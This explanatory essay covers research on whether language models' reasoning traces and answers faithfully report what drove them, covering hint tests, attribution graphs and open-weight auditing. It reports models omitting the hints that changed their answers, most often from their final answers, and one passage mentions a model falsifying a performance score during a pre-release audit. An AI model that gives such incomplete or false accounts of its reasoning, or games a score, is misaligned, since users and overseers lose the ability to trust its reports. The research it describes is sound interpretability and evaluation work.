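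Lindsey and colleagues found a simple mismatch between how a model added 36 and 59 and how it said it had added them. In the attribution graph, one path estimated that the result was near 92 and another determined that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Schoolbooks explain addition this way, and the model had learned to explain sums from similar texts. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes another kind of mismatch, in which a model reaches the correct answer despite a mistake in its written steps that would lead anyone following them to a different result.

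To measure how often such accounts leave out something important, researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the model mentions it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with two reasoning models. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with each of several hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced, and another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that it depended on the hint. It did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The kind of hint also mattered:

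| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's technical data | 69.9% |
| "The automatic grading system expects this answer" | 77.7% |
| "Someone obtained this answer without permission" | 79.4% |

The models most often left out the influence of the two hints at the top. These hints also most resemble ordinary conversations, in which users often tell a chatbot what it said earlier or what an expert thinks.

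The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases in Young's study, nearly twice as often as in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model could explain the difference. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%.

Many users read only the final answer, which leaves out more than the reasoning does. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that in 55.4% of cases the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint and none of the answers did.

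Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they have recognised. That may be too strong, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter gives no reasons at all. But a user who reads only such a reply still doesn't learn about the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests mistake incomplete accounts for false ones, since any short text has to omit most of what happens in a network. For some models, more than half of the accounts that hint tests classed as unfaithful counted as faithful by other measures. This is a fair objection to calling a model dishonest, but it matters less to a user who has mentioned a professor's opinion and wants to know whether it changed the answer, because an incomplete account can omit that.

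The user can find out without access to the weights by asking the question again in a new conversation, without mentioning the professor. The researchers made the same comparison, and it works like checking a lender's counterfactual statement by entering different figures. But chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so the user would have to ask both versions several times, which few people will do for an everyday question.

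### What open weights allow others to check

Specialists can run such tests thousands of times for everyone else, and open weights make this easier. A downloaded model stays the same, so others can repeat a test exactly. Young ran the models through an online service, so he couldn't rule out that DeepSeek-R1 had changed since Anthropic's test. Researchers can also read the full reasoning text of open-weight models, whereas several companies with closed models show only a summary.

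Outsiders can also use the methods for looking inside models with downloadable weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing attribution graphs of popular open-weight models, and the website Neuronpedia lets people explore the graphs without installing anything. Anthropic also released code for its 2026 method, and *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders depend on what Anthropic chooses to report about it. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, Anthropic's researchers saw the word "manipulation" become active while the model was falsifying a performance score, which nobody outside the company could have observed.

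Critics object that the word "open" suggests an understanding nobody has. Mozilla warns that open weights do not mean open source, and Gao and colleagues write of neural networks in general that "we still understand very little about how they work". A large open-weight model fails Lipton's tests of simulatability and decomposability. The label "open-weight" is not always reliable even in the narrow sense that the weights can be downloaded. Young describes all 12 models as open-weight but lists the size of one, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, as undisclosed, although anyone who could download the weights could count them.

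AI2 has published the weights, data and code of the larger OLMo model in Young's test, but this full openness does not guarantee that the model's answers show users what influenced them. When a hint changed the model's answer, a keyword search found the hint in 89.6% of its reasoning texts but in only 1.3% of its answers.
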